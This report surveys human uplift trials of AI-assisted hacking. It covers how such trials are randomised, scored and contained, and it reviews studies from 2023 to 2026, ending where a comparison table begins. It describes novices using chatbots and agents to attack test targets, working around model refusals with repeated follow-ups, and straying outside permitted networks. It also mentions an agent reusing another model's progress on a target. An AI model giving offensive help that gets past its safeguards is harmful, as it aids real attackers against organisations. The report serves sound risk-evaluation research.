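# Human uplift studies of AI-assisted hacking: design, measurement and results

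## What a hacking uplift study measures

A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without access to AI. In a hacking study, participants attack isolated machines that researchers have set up for the purpose. Suppose 100 people of similar background each have a day to take control of the same test machine. A randomly chosen half, the AI arm, may use an AI model. The rest, the control arm, work with ordinary tools and web search. If 20 of the 50 people in the AI arm succeed and 12 of the 50 in the control arm do, the success rates are 40% and 24%, and the uplift is 16 percentage points.

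Uplift is an average difference between two groups, so it doesn't show how AI affected any one participant. In principle, each person has two results, one with AI (Y₁) and one without (Y₀), where 1 is success and 0 is failure. Researchers want the average of Y₁ − Y₀ over everyone in the trial, which statisticians call the average treatment effect. They can't observe both results for the same person on the same attempt, so they estimate this average by subtracting the success rate of the control arm, which works without AI, from that of the AI arm. A gap of 16 percentage points could mean that AI helped eight people in fifty succeed and caused nobody to fail, or that it helped twelve succeed and caused four to fail.

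With 50 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval around the 16-point difference runs from about −2 to 34, so the imagined trial could not rule out that AI made no difference.

Having access to a model is also different from using it. If only 40 of the 50 people in the AI arm open the model, the 16 points measure the effect of offering it, known as the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing by the share who used it (16 ÷ 0.8) gives an estimated effect of 20 points among users, assuming access alone had no effect on those who never opened the model and nobody in the control arm had access to one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 proposed rules for such trials, treats the first figure as the main result and the second as a check on it.

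The same guidelines avoid the word "uplift" because it presupposes that AI helps. Access can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse, so a trial can find negative uplift. Organisations also use the word differently. OpenAI, for example, has used it for gains from one model version to the next, with no human participants involved. In this report, uplift means the change that AI access causes in what people achieve, whether positive or negative.

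### Model ability, human uplift and harm

Uplift is different from a model's own ability, which developers usually measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that the model attempts without a human participant. A high benchmark score does not guarantee that people who use the model will do better. Models do well on biology benchmarks, but in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

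The gap is even wider in hacking. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from an earlier trial at the research organisation RAND to an agent, meaning AI that runs commands and pursues a goal over many steps. Almost no participants in the earlier trial had solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance. It used newer models than the chatbots had, and it ran commands itself instead of relying on a person to type them, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. A chatbot user has to know what to ask, type the commands correctly and notice when an answer is wrong, and failing at any of these can waste some of the model's ability. The retest had no control arm, so it did not measure uplift.

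Harm in the world lies further off still. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the expected yearly damage from a type of attack into four factors:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

A hacking trial mainly measures the third factor, the chance of success, and only for the targets and people in the trial. If AI doubles that chance from 5% to 10% and nothing else changes, expected harm doubles. If AI also increases the number of attackers by 50%, expected harm triples, but a trial with a fixed list of participants would not detect the increase in attackers.

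Murray and colleagues estimated the factors for nine attack scenarios using experts and language models playing experts. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no one factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their human experts, who worked through one scenario, disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about chances of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 while a count has no upper limit. Even a flawless trial would not settle the most disputed inputs.

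### The stages of an intrusion

An attack on an organisation usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run. The attacker then looks for a weakness, perhaps a program that nobody has updated, and exploits it to gain a foothold, the first working access to a machine inside the target. That access often carries only an ordinary user's rights, so the attacker next tries to gain higher privileges, ideally an administrator's. The machine that was easiest to enter rarely holds what the attacker came for, so the attacker usually has to move to other machines before reaching the objective, such as copying customer records or shutting a system down.

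These stages form an attack chain in which most stages depend on the one before, so small changes at each stage compound. If 70% of the people who reach each of six stages get past it, about 12% finish the chain (0.7⁶). If 80% do, about 26% finish. But if one stage stops everyone in both arms, a trial that counts only completed attacks will measure zero uplift, however much AI helped with earlier stages.

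Researchers mostly describe these stages using the shared vocabulary of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the entries come mainly from published threat intelligence and incident reports. In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's goal in taking an action, such as obtaining passwords; a technique is a way to achieve that goal; and a procedure is the specific form that a technique took in a real attack. Several tactics closely match the stages above, including Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement (moving to other machines). Others, such as Stealth, apply throughout the operation.

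The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Older studies refer to 14 tactics because MITRE split Defense Evasion into two tactics in April 2026. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may skip some, so an ATT&CK label shows what kind of action a participant took but not how far they had progressed. A trial's designers have to set the order themselves.

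The October edition also added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its record of real campaigns. Such cases show that attackers use AI, but estimating what the same attackers would have achieved without it requires a study with a control arm.

### Dividing people between the arms

Random assignment leaves who gets AI to chance rather than to the participants or researchers. Otherwise, enthusiasts would be more likely to end up in the AI arm, and their skill or motivation would look like an effect of the model. With enough people, random assignment spreads such differences evenly between the arms, including those that nobody thought to measure.

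With few participants, random assignment may not balance skill between the arms, and a few experienced hackers in one arm can outweigh the AI's effect on the result. Stratification reduces this risk. Researchers first sort participants into bands, for instance by hacking skill, and then randomly assign people within each band. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a controlled study of penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), used pairs instead of larger bands. It matched participants mainly on testing experience, then randomly chose which member of each pair could use an AI coding agent and which had to work without any language model.

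That study has a parallel-group design, in which each person works under only one condition. In a crossover design, each person works under both conditions in random order and serves as their own control. *Registration of phase 3 crossover trials on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Zeng, Qureshi and colleagues, 2020) explains that this removes differences between people from the comparison, so a crossover trial can usually detect the same effect with fewer participants. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), an experiment on repairing vulnerable code, used a crossover design. Each participant fixed two programs by hand and two with AI, with half an hour for each. For every program, some participants worked by hand and others with AI.

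The weakness of a crossover is carryover, when the first condition still has an effect during the second. Zeng and colleagues consider the design unsuitable where an early treatment changes the participant permanently, and teaching has nearly that effect. A beginner who learns from a model how to approach a locked-down server still knows it when working without the model, which raises the scores without AI and shrinks the measured uplift. Participants also cannot attack the same machine twice as if for the first time, so each person needs several targets of similar difficulty. Crossovers suit short, separate tasks better than long attack chains. They are uncommon in medicine as well. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, cites a review of 1,122 randomised trials in which 953 were parallel-group and 98 were crossover.

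### What makes these trials hard to run

In mid-2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and reported the results in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a RAND-led project. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, about the size of the imagined trial above. Biology was the most common subject, and cybersecurity was one of several others. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews cover little of the developers' private trials.

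Paskov and colleagues drew nine difficulties from the interviews and rated each by how far it stems from the nature of language models. Realistic tasks, recruitment, documentation and the interpretation of old results are problems in other fields too, and the standard remedies mostly still work. Those remedies fall short for four others: deciding what the control arm may use, accounting for differences in people's skill with AI, keeping the control arm from using AI, and dealing with participants who know which arm they are in. Only the possibility that the model changes during the trial received the top rating.

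Paskov and colleagues do not rank the difficulties by field, but some probably affect hacking studies more than studies in other fields. One is that models change. An interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity study saw a model start refusing more requests after an update, and pointed out that a three-month trial could end up comparing two different products without anyone noticing. A developer can prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a frozen version, but the results can still become outdated. RAND published the results of its human trial in May 2026, and four weeks later it published the retest, in which an agent running on newer models solved the same challenges.

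Refusals can affect the measured uplift even when the model stays the same. An attacker and a company's own security tester often need the same help, so a model that refuses attackers will sometimes also refuse testers or participants in an authorised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of those with AI access in that RAND trial of 157 people met refusals. Such a trial measures the uplift from a model together with its safeguards. Someone using a model without safeguards might gain more, but researchers would need access to such a model to measure that.

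Hacking trials may also enrol people with very different levels of skill, from those who have never used a command line to those who break into networks for a living. If a target is so easy that the professionals all succeed without AI, or so hard that the novices all fail even with it, the trial will measure no uplift for that group. Skill at using AI varies separately from hacking skill. One of Paskov's interviewees expected a person new to chatbots to gain little at first, but more after six months of practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that finding out whether AI helps one skill group more than another takes about four times as many participants as measuring the overall effect.

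Real criminals do not sign up for trials, so studies use students and security staff, who have different motives and much less to lose. The systems they attack are also substitutes for real targets. The interviewee with the cybersecurity study worried that if the test environment is unrealistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another warned against reading too much into a null result, because finding no uplift on one route into a system does not rule out uplift on untested routes. Unlike patients in a drug trial, participants in the control arm can cheat, because anyone can open a chatbot in a browser tab. Researchers respond with locked-down laptops and network blocks, and some offer an amnesty afterwards to participants who admit to cheating.

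### The parts of a study

A hacking study first needs a result it can verify, and a break-in provides an unusually clear one. The simplest trials give the AI arm a chatbot that answers in text, while the person runs every command. Many use a capture-the-flag challenge as the target, which participants solve by obtaining a secret string that they can reach only by breaking the system. Others build a cyber range, an isolated network that imitates an organisation's. The target's flaws may be known vulnerabilities, which are publicly documented, or unknown ones that participants must discover themselves. This choice largely determines how much a web search can help the control arm.

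Researchers also have to decide who counts as a novice and how to test participants' skill before assigning them to an arm. Many participants never finish, so a study needs a way to score partial progress through the attack chain and to handle time data for people who run out of time. Replacing the chatbot with an agent changes the participant's job from typing commands to giving direction. Researchers can then compare novices who have AI with professionals who don't, or measure how much AI helps the professionals themselves. Trials with software developers offer some indirect evidence on the second question. Most targets so far have not been actively defended. Adding live defenders, who may have AI of their own, makes a trial more like a real intrusion but much more expensive to run.

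## Why a break-in is easier to verify than a biological result

Biology is the most common subject of human uplift studies, but it is a difficult one. The argument that hacking suits these studies better rests on four premises. Researchers can copy software exactly, so participants can attack real software. A successful attack leaves a trace that a program can check. An attempt takes hours, after which researchers can restore the target and use it again. An attack on an isolated network harms nobody. All four are largely true, but they only show that a hacking trial can establish what happened in the test, not what would happen in an attack on a working organisation.

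### Attacking the real software

A copy of a web server program has the same flaws as the original. If the settings match too, an attack that works on the copy will work on a company's server. Researchers can also give every participant an identical target. In *Beyond Automation*, each of the 40 participants had a separate, identically configured test network for eight hours, so no one could break another participant's target or make it easier to attack.

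Because biologists can't hand novices a dangerous virus, the 2025 wet-lab trial, which ran in a working biology laboratory, used a harmless substitute to test the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. According to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, the substitute can't replicate by itself and is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The researchers also split the work into separate tasks, which participants never joined into one project, and supplied the DNA for the virus-production task. Completing the workflow meant succeeding at three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed it.

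A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States used a different stand-in. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and gave five of them ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. The task, which took about three days, was to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. The researchers considered it a reasonable proxy for procedures that a malicious person might need. They rank safety first among five properties of a good test procedure, ahead of how well the procedure represents a real threat. These two properties conflict in biology, but a hacking trial can usually be both safe and representative.

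Researchers can also avoid the danger by asking for answers instead of laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked through many written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, typically did one coding task, either with or without AI. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), instead of the probability p.

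The AI models overlapped heavily with those in the wet-lab trial, so models of the same generation produced a large gain on written and coded problems but no detectable gain in completing the laboratory workflow. The participants and tasks also differed, so the move from the screen to the laboratory may not explain the whole gap. Still, a trial using only written answers would have suggested a much larger effect. Hacking does not have this divide between written answers and laboratory work, because participants carry out the attack by typing commands.

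Researchers can't copy a cloud service that runs only on its provider's machines, and they can copy a power station's control software but not its turbines. Exact copying works best for ordinary company networks, which most hacking trials imitate.

### A result that a program can check

In the simplest case, researchers make the flag a long random string and put it in a file that only the target's administrator can read. A participant who submits the right string has almost certainly gained that access, and a program can compare the two strings instantly. A script can also look for a file that a participant could create only with a privileged shell (a command line with an administrator's rights). If a participant reports an input that crashes a program, researchers can run the same input on a fresh copy of the program and see whether it crashes again.

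Accurate scoring matters because errors shrink the measured uplift. If scorers make mistakes equally often in both arms, then on average:

measured difference = true difference × (share of successes scored correctly + share of failures scored correctly − 1)

In the imagined trial with success rates of 40% and 24%, scorers who are right 90% of the time about both successes and failures would record rates of about 42% and 29%. The measured uplift would fall from 16 points to 13, and the trial would need about two-thirds more participants to have the same chance of detecting it. With a well-placed flag, scoring is almost always right for both successes and failures, so the measured uplift and the number of participants needed barely change.

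The formula fails if scorers treat the arms differently. Someone who knows which participants had AI might judge their work more generously and create a difference where none exists. A program that compares strings can't introduce this bias. To prevent it, the wet-lab trial needed secret participant codes and two couriers, who mixed samples from both arms before the scorers saw them.

The wet-lab trial used objective measurements too, from an automated cell counter, DNA sequencing and a test for viral genetic material. But most of these instruments return a quantity, and somebody has to decide how much is enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the researchers added an easier pass mark for the warm-up task on the second day because so few people had passed. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which arm, they cut the virus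 yield required for success to a fifth of what it had been, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach it. Both changes were reasonable, but they affected the number of successes. Designers of a hacking study still choose where to put the flag, but nobody has to decide afterwards whether a participant got close enough to it.

In the Los Alamos pilot, two objective checks gave different results. With two attempts allowed, three of the five people without AI and four of the five with it passed the checks for all three days. Researchers then analysed the samples by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, and found proinsulin from two people without AI and three with it. One person in each group had passed every daily check without producing detectable proinsulin. Experts had also helped participants who got stuck, so even the confirmed successes were not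 entirely the participants' own.

Intermediate steps are even harder to score. In the wet-lab trial's DNA-assembly task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection of 17, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original scoring, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

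*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the laboratory bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The chat transcripts also contained several serious AI mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

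The 12 finished results remained valid because DNA sequencing had confirmed them. But the reanalysis attributed to bad advice part of what had looked like a lack of manual skill among the participants who failed. Even this reanalysis concentrated on a computational step, partly because researchers could easily verify its outcome from notebooks. In a hacking trial, researchers can record every command and every reply from the target, so they depend less on what participants write down.

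A program can mark fixed answers to biology questions as easily as it checks a flag, and most of the questions that Zhang and colleagues used had such answers. But a correct answer shows only that the person knew or found it, and a few participants found questions online from two of the benchmarks. Free-form answers still require judgement. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested an automatic grader for written laboratory instructions and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study.

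### Hours instead of weeks

The RAND hacking trial had 157 participants and the wet-lab trial had 153. RAND's participants had eight hours each, while those in the wet-lab trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation with a researcher on that team. That is about $12,400 per participant. Shorter attempts would not reduce the cost proportionally, because most of it was fixed, and the METR researcher thinks the supply of skilled staff is a greater limit than money.

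Shorter attempts could still allow much larger trials. The wet-lab trial offered its participants about 24,000 hours of work in total, enough to give nearly 3,000 people eight hours each. With success rates around 6%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the arms would shrink from about 7.5 percentage points to 1.7. However, it would probably be too hard to find 3,000 willing people, and hacking trials so far have been much smaller.

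The wet-lab trial needed the extra precision. Its researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. The Los Alamos pilot was far too small for a firm conclusion. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task and one of the five without it did, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should concentrate on describing how people use AI rather than testing for statistical significance.

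That advice suits a field in which each attempt takes days. Hacking researchers have time to test a target on a few dozen people and adjust its difficulty before the trial begins, though this doesn't guarantee a well-chosen target. Aguirre and colleagues report that nearly everyone in the RAND trial failed the harder attack chains with or without AI, much as nearly everyone failed the laboratory workflow.

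Researchers can also reuse a hacking target. A snapshot of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) lets them return it to its starting state, and they can keep the snapshot for years. RAND did this when it gave the same challenges to AI agents, for under $20 in total model fees. The resets were imperfect, however, and Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target. If this happened in a human trial, a participant could get credit for a break-in that someone else had partly completed.

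Keeping targets consistent takes work even when they are easy to copy. *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints*, which draws on five experiments with human participants, describes difficulties in managing test networks for many people and making sure participants could finish in the time available. When the same person attacked more than one network, the content also had to vary so that people did not improve just through practice.

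### Containing the attack

The wet-lab trial needed approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, and safety officers watched the participants throughout. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that a test procedure should use no hazardous materials and that no likely mistake should be able to create any. This standard rules out direct tests of most of what biosecurity researchers would like to know.

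A hacking trial can prevent most of the harm by using a network with no route to the outside. Participants can carry out the whole attack with the tools that real attackers use, and researchers can then delete the damage. The network has to be truly isolated, because some participants go outside the permitted area. In *Beyond Automation*, 15 of the 20 people with AI attacked or scanned at least one machine outside it, compared with 2 of the 20 without AI. On a live network, they could have affected other people's systems.

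A participant who learns to break into an isolated server keeps that skill after the trial. If someone finds an unknown vulnerability in the target's current commercial software, the same attack may work on every organisation that uses the software until the vendor fixes it. Researchers therefore need a plan for reporting new flaws. Trials that use only known vulnerabilities avoid this problem.

### What a captured flag leaves out

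A correct flag proves that the participant obtained the string, but not how. Participants can share flags, though researchers can guard against this by giving each copy of the target a different string. Unintended routes are harder to rule out. Suppose designers build a target to test whether participants can exploit a database flaw, but forget to change a default password. A participant who guesses the password gets the flag. A real attacker would use the same shortcut, so the break-in is genuine, but the trial no longer measures the intended skill. Screen recordings and command logs help researchers find such cases.

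Some hacking tests have no single string to find. A penetration tester normally looks for as many weaknesses as possible, and somebody has to judge how serious each one is. *Beyond Automation* used two experts for this, and they agreed on the severity of about 90% of the 128 findings. That is good agreement, but relying on expert judgment gives up part of the advantage that hacking has over biology.

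A bigger problem is that a trial ending when the participant reads a file leaves much of a real attack untested. Attackers usually need to stay unnoticed, at least until they have what they came for. Many also need access that survives a restart or a password change. To make money, they have to find data that someone will pay for, or disrupt a business badly enough that it pays a ransom, and then collect the payment without being caught.

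Leaving out defenders can distort the measured uplift. Suppose 20% of people without AI and 40% of people with AI capture the flag. Suppose also that AI makes people faster but easier to detect, so that defenders on a real network would stop 60% of the otherwise successful attacks by people with AI and 30% of those by people without it. The real success rates would then be 16% (0.4 × 0.4) with AI and 14% (0.2 × 0.7) without it. Even if every capture were verified correctly, the trial would show an uplift of 20 percentage points, when the uplift against a defended network was 2. If AI made people harder to detect instead, the trial could understate the uplift. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests on passive targets also leave out whatever AI does for the defenders, and that future tests should include people who can detect and counter an attack.

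Researchers can make the setting more realistic without giving up flags. The *ReSCIND PsyCCDef Dataset Cover Sheet*, from the American intelligence research agency IARPA, describes an experiment in which participants collected flags as they completed tasks in an imitation of a typical company network. But an imitation lacks the staff who might open a malicious attachment or notice a strange login, and the forgotten accounts, half-finished repairs and passwords saved in old documents that build up in a real network. Some of these would help an attacker and others would get in the way, so researchers can't assume that a test network is easier or harder to attack than a real one.

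### From a verified result to a forecast

Even if a trial shows beyond doubt that AI doubled the number of people who captured a flag, a forecaster still has to estimate the other factors in Murray and colleagues' formula for expected harm and judge whether the doubling would hold for other targets and people. Scoring the flag more accurately doesn't help with either task.

Biosecurity researchers have tried to estimate the gap between uplift in a trial and harm in the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the wet-lab trial in which AI multiplied novices' success by five, and they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The doubling is a judgement, not a measurement, but it shows that people who study the question don't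 expect harm in the world to rise in proportion to uplift in a trial.

METR's researcher also does not know whether laboratory trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the laboratory. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. The agents' success on RAND's harder challenges suggests that the same applies to hacking.

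Forecasts about cyberattacks are also easier to check, in principle, than forecasts about human-caused outbreaks, because cyberattacks are common enough to compare a prediction with the following year's count and such outbreaks are too rare. But the records of cyberattacks are poor, since many victims never report an attack and investigators often can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

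## Trials of chatbot assistance, 2023 to 2026

Five studies date from the years when AI help with hacking mostly meant a chatbot, so the person still typed every command. They range from a case study of one beginner to a randomised trial with 157 participants. The large trial's estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from chance, while one of the smaller studies found a clearer gain on easier tasks.

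The earliest trial took place in June 2023. For *Hacking with AI*, a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, Hamin and Scott (2024) asked four people to play online "wargames", puzzles that teach the basics of breaking into systems. Three had no coding experience and the fourth had three years of it. Over a week, each person played two games, searching the files of a remote machine in one and looking for weaknesses in a website in the other. Each level hid the password to the next, and the levels became steadily harder. On each level, a participant used either ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, or Google and other web resources.

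Hamin and Scott timed each level and asked participants to rate its difficulty, but they published observations instead of a numerical comparison. Participants found ChatGPT much faster than a search engine when they needed one particular command. It helped less with open-ended problems and refused more questions on the levels that most resembled real hacking. Some participants felt they understood less of what they were doing than when they worked through search results.

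The chatbot's mistakes were most harmful when a beginner couldn't spot them. One level required participants to work backwards from a piece of code to the text it had scrambled. ChatGPT once gave an answer with 25 of its 30 characters correct, including those at both ends, so it looked right at a glance. One participant spent more than an hour working from a wrong value the chatbot had given. That version of ChatGPT couldn't run code but would still state what a program would output, and participants disagreed about whether it was running the program or guessing.

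Four people are far too few to estimate uplift. They also switched tools as the levels grew harder, and Hamin and Scott don't report how they chose the tool for each level, so the recorded times might reflect a level's difficulty as much as the tool. The experiment is more useful as a source of hypotheses. It suggests that a chatbot speeds up small, well-defined steps, and that novices lose some of this gain because they can't check its answers.

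### Practice or AI?

Meta ran a larger study the following year as part of *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests of its Llama 3 models. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security. The other half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise, so these novices probably knew much more about computers than most of the people in the 2023 experiment.

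Each participant first spent an hour on a challenge from Hack The Box, an online service for practising hacking, with search engines but no language model. They then had an hour for a different challenge of similar difficulty and were encouraged to use Llama 3 405B in a chat window. Wan and colleagues counted how many of four phases each person completed: scanning the network, identifying a vulnerability, exploiting it and gaining higher privileges.

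Novices completed 22% more phases with the model, and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice completed all four phases in either hour. The 22% is a relative change, so the absolute gain may be small. If novices averaged one phase without the model, they completed about 1.2 with it.

Because everyone worked without AI first, the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of going second. Each person's change between the two hours has three parts, apart from luck:

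change = effect of AI + effect of going second + effect of the different challenge

People usually do better in the second hour because they have just spent an hour practising. If that practice let the average novice complete 0.2 more phases and AI added nothing, the study would still record a gain of 0.2 phases in the hour with AI. Recruiting more people would make this figure more precise but no more accurate, since practice would raise everyone's second result.

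A crossover in random order removes most of the bias from practice, because half of the participants use AI first. Let A be the effect of AI and P the effect of practice. For people who use AI second, the difference between their results with and without AI is A + P. For people who use it first, the difference is A − P, because practice helps the hour without AI. The average of the two is A. This assumes that practice helps equally in either order, so carryover from what participants learned from the model can still distort the result. Differences in difficulty between challenges cancel in the same way if half the participants attempt each challenge with AI and half without.

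Wan and colleagues list practice as one possible explanation of their results, along with two factors that would have made the model look less helpful. Some participants were rushed in their second session because they had meetings scheduled. Some also hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete output. One answer in the published examples took 37 seconds to appear. With biases in both directions, it is unclear whether the true effect on novices was larger or smaller than 22%.

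The participants' comments help explain why experts gained so little. Novices reported less mental effort and felt they learned faster. Experts were less enthusiastic, and one said the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try, which is where an expert would most want help.

### A randomised trial with 157 people

RAND's trial avoided order effects by assigning people to separate arms. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned the trial to study attackers below expert level. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half had access to leading chatbots of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half had no AI. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating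 systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants faced three complete attack chains.

Aguirre and colleagues report that AI access raised completion of the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI access. The estimated uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant for any skill group.

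The 18-point gain is uncertain because dividing 157 people by both arm and skill leaves small groups. If half of them were novices, each arm would have about 39 novices. If 20% of the novices finished without AI and 38% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 38 percentage points.

The comparison between skill groups would be even less certain. If the other half of the participants finished 50% of the time without AI and 55% with it, the interval around the 13-point gap between the two groups' gains would run from about −17 to 43. RAND's result is therefore weak evidence that novices gain more, and Aguirre and colleagues also call the evidence limited. The gap may also exist because many technical participants could finish the easiest chain unaided, which would have left them less room to improve on it.

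Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Those who finished a challenge were faster with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers could therefore learn more from the same participants by recording partial progress and time as well as completed chains.

### Refusals as part of the treatment

Half of the participants in RAND's AI arm encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants (about one in five of everyone with AI access) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say that refusals made participants less efficient.

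The estimates need no correction for these refusals as a measure of how much the companies' products help attackers, because an attacker who opened an account would have met similar obstacles. They are probably too low as a measure of how much the same models could help an attacker if the safeguards were removed.

Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't can't reliably show how much refusals hindered them, because access to AI was assigned at random but refusals were not. In the 2023 experiment, participants met more refusals as they reached levels closer to real hacking. If the same happened at RAND, the people who met refusals would include many of those who had progressed furthest, and refusals might even appear to help. Alternatively, people who were struggling may have asked more questions and so met more refusals, which would make refusals look like a greater hindrance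 than they were. Researchers could measure the effect of refusals by randomly giving some participants a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

Safeguards also differed between the studies. Wan and colleagues present Meta's results as the risk without guardrails, meaning without the separate filter Meta released to block requests for help with attacks. The RAND and Meta studies also differ in models, participants, targets and time allowed, so comparing them can't show how much the refusals mattered.

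### Tasks within a novice's reach

Almost no one completed RAND's harder chains. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues, 2026) used tasks chosen because a beginner might manage them. A script kiddie is an opportunistic attacker with little skill. The eight tasks covered five of the tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue, and experts checked that people could feasibly complete the steps in each task. The 38 novices made 101 attempts, either with code generated by mid-2025 language models or with only the internet.

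People with the AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), the clearest gain in any of the five studies. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

In a second, less conclusive analysis, Che and colleagues estimated the effect for each task separately and then combined the eight estimates. They used the common-language effect size, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the code gets further than one without it. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The combined estimate was 0.59, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.72, so it was consistent with no effect.

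The two analyses don't contradict each other. The 101 attempts were spread over eight tasks, which leaves about 13 per task, or six or seven per condition if evenly divided, so the estimates for individual tasks are very imprecise. Che and colleagues attribute the uncertain result to the small number of tasks. The group with AI-generated code completed more steps in seven of the eight. If AI made no difference and each task was equally likely to favour either group, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. The code probably helped with these tasks, but the study is much weaker evidence about other tasks.

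Getting one step further is not the same as completing an attack, and an extra step is a larger share of a short task than of a long one. The comparison concerned generated code, so the treatment was narrower than open access to a chatbot. Refusals probably had little effect, because the ten models the team tested seldom refused individual steps. Among participants who completed tasks under both conditions, the weaker performers gained the most.

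The fifth study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), followed a single beginner, who was one of its two authors. She was an undergraduate with about six years of work in IT systems but no experience of capture-the-flag challenges. She used Cybersecurity AI, an open-source framework that lets language models operate hacking tools, so this was not strictly a chatbot study. She ran it mostly with two older Claude models. After practising on other challenges, she attempted five from a past Austrian national competition and solved four.

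Schachner and Wachter compared her with 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges and answered a survey. She was about as fast as the average respondent on some challenges, but she spent longer than any of them on two, including the one she failed to solve after ten hours and twenty attempts.

None of this measures uplift, because nobody knows how she would have done without the framework. The respondents weren't a control arm, since they chose to answer the survey, reported their own times and often used AI in their work; only 31% said they had no experience of doing so. For two of the challenges, the solve rates came from four people. Schachner and Wachter ran no significance tests because they had only one case.

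Their study is more informative about how the AI helped. The participant wrote that not knowing where to start was a major obstacle and that the AI gave her an overview of possible approaches. This fits RAND's finding that novices gained most at the start of a chain, although one person's account is only weak additional evidence.

### The five studies side by side

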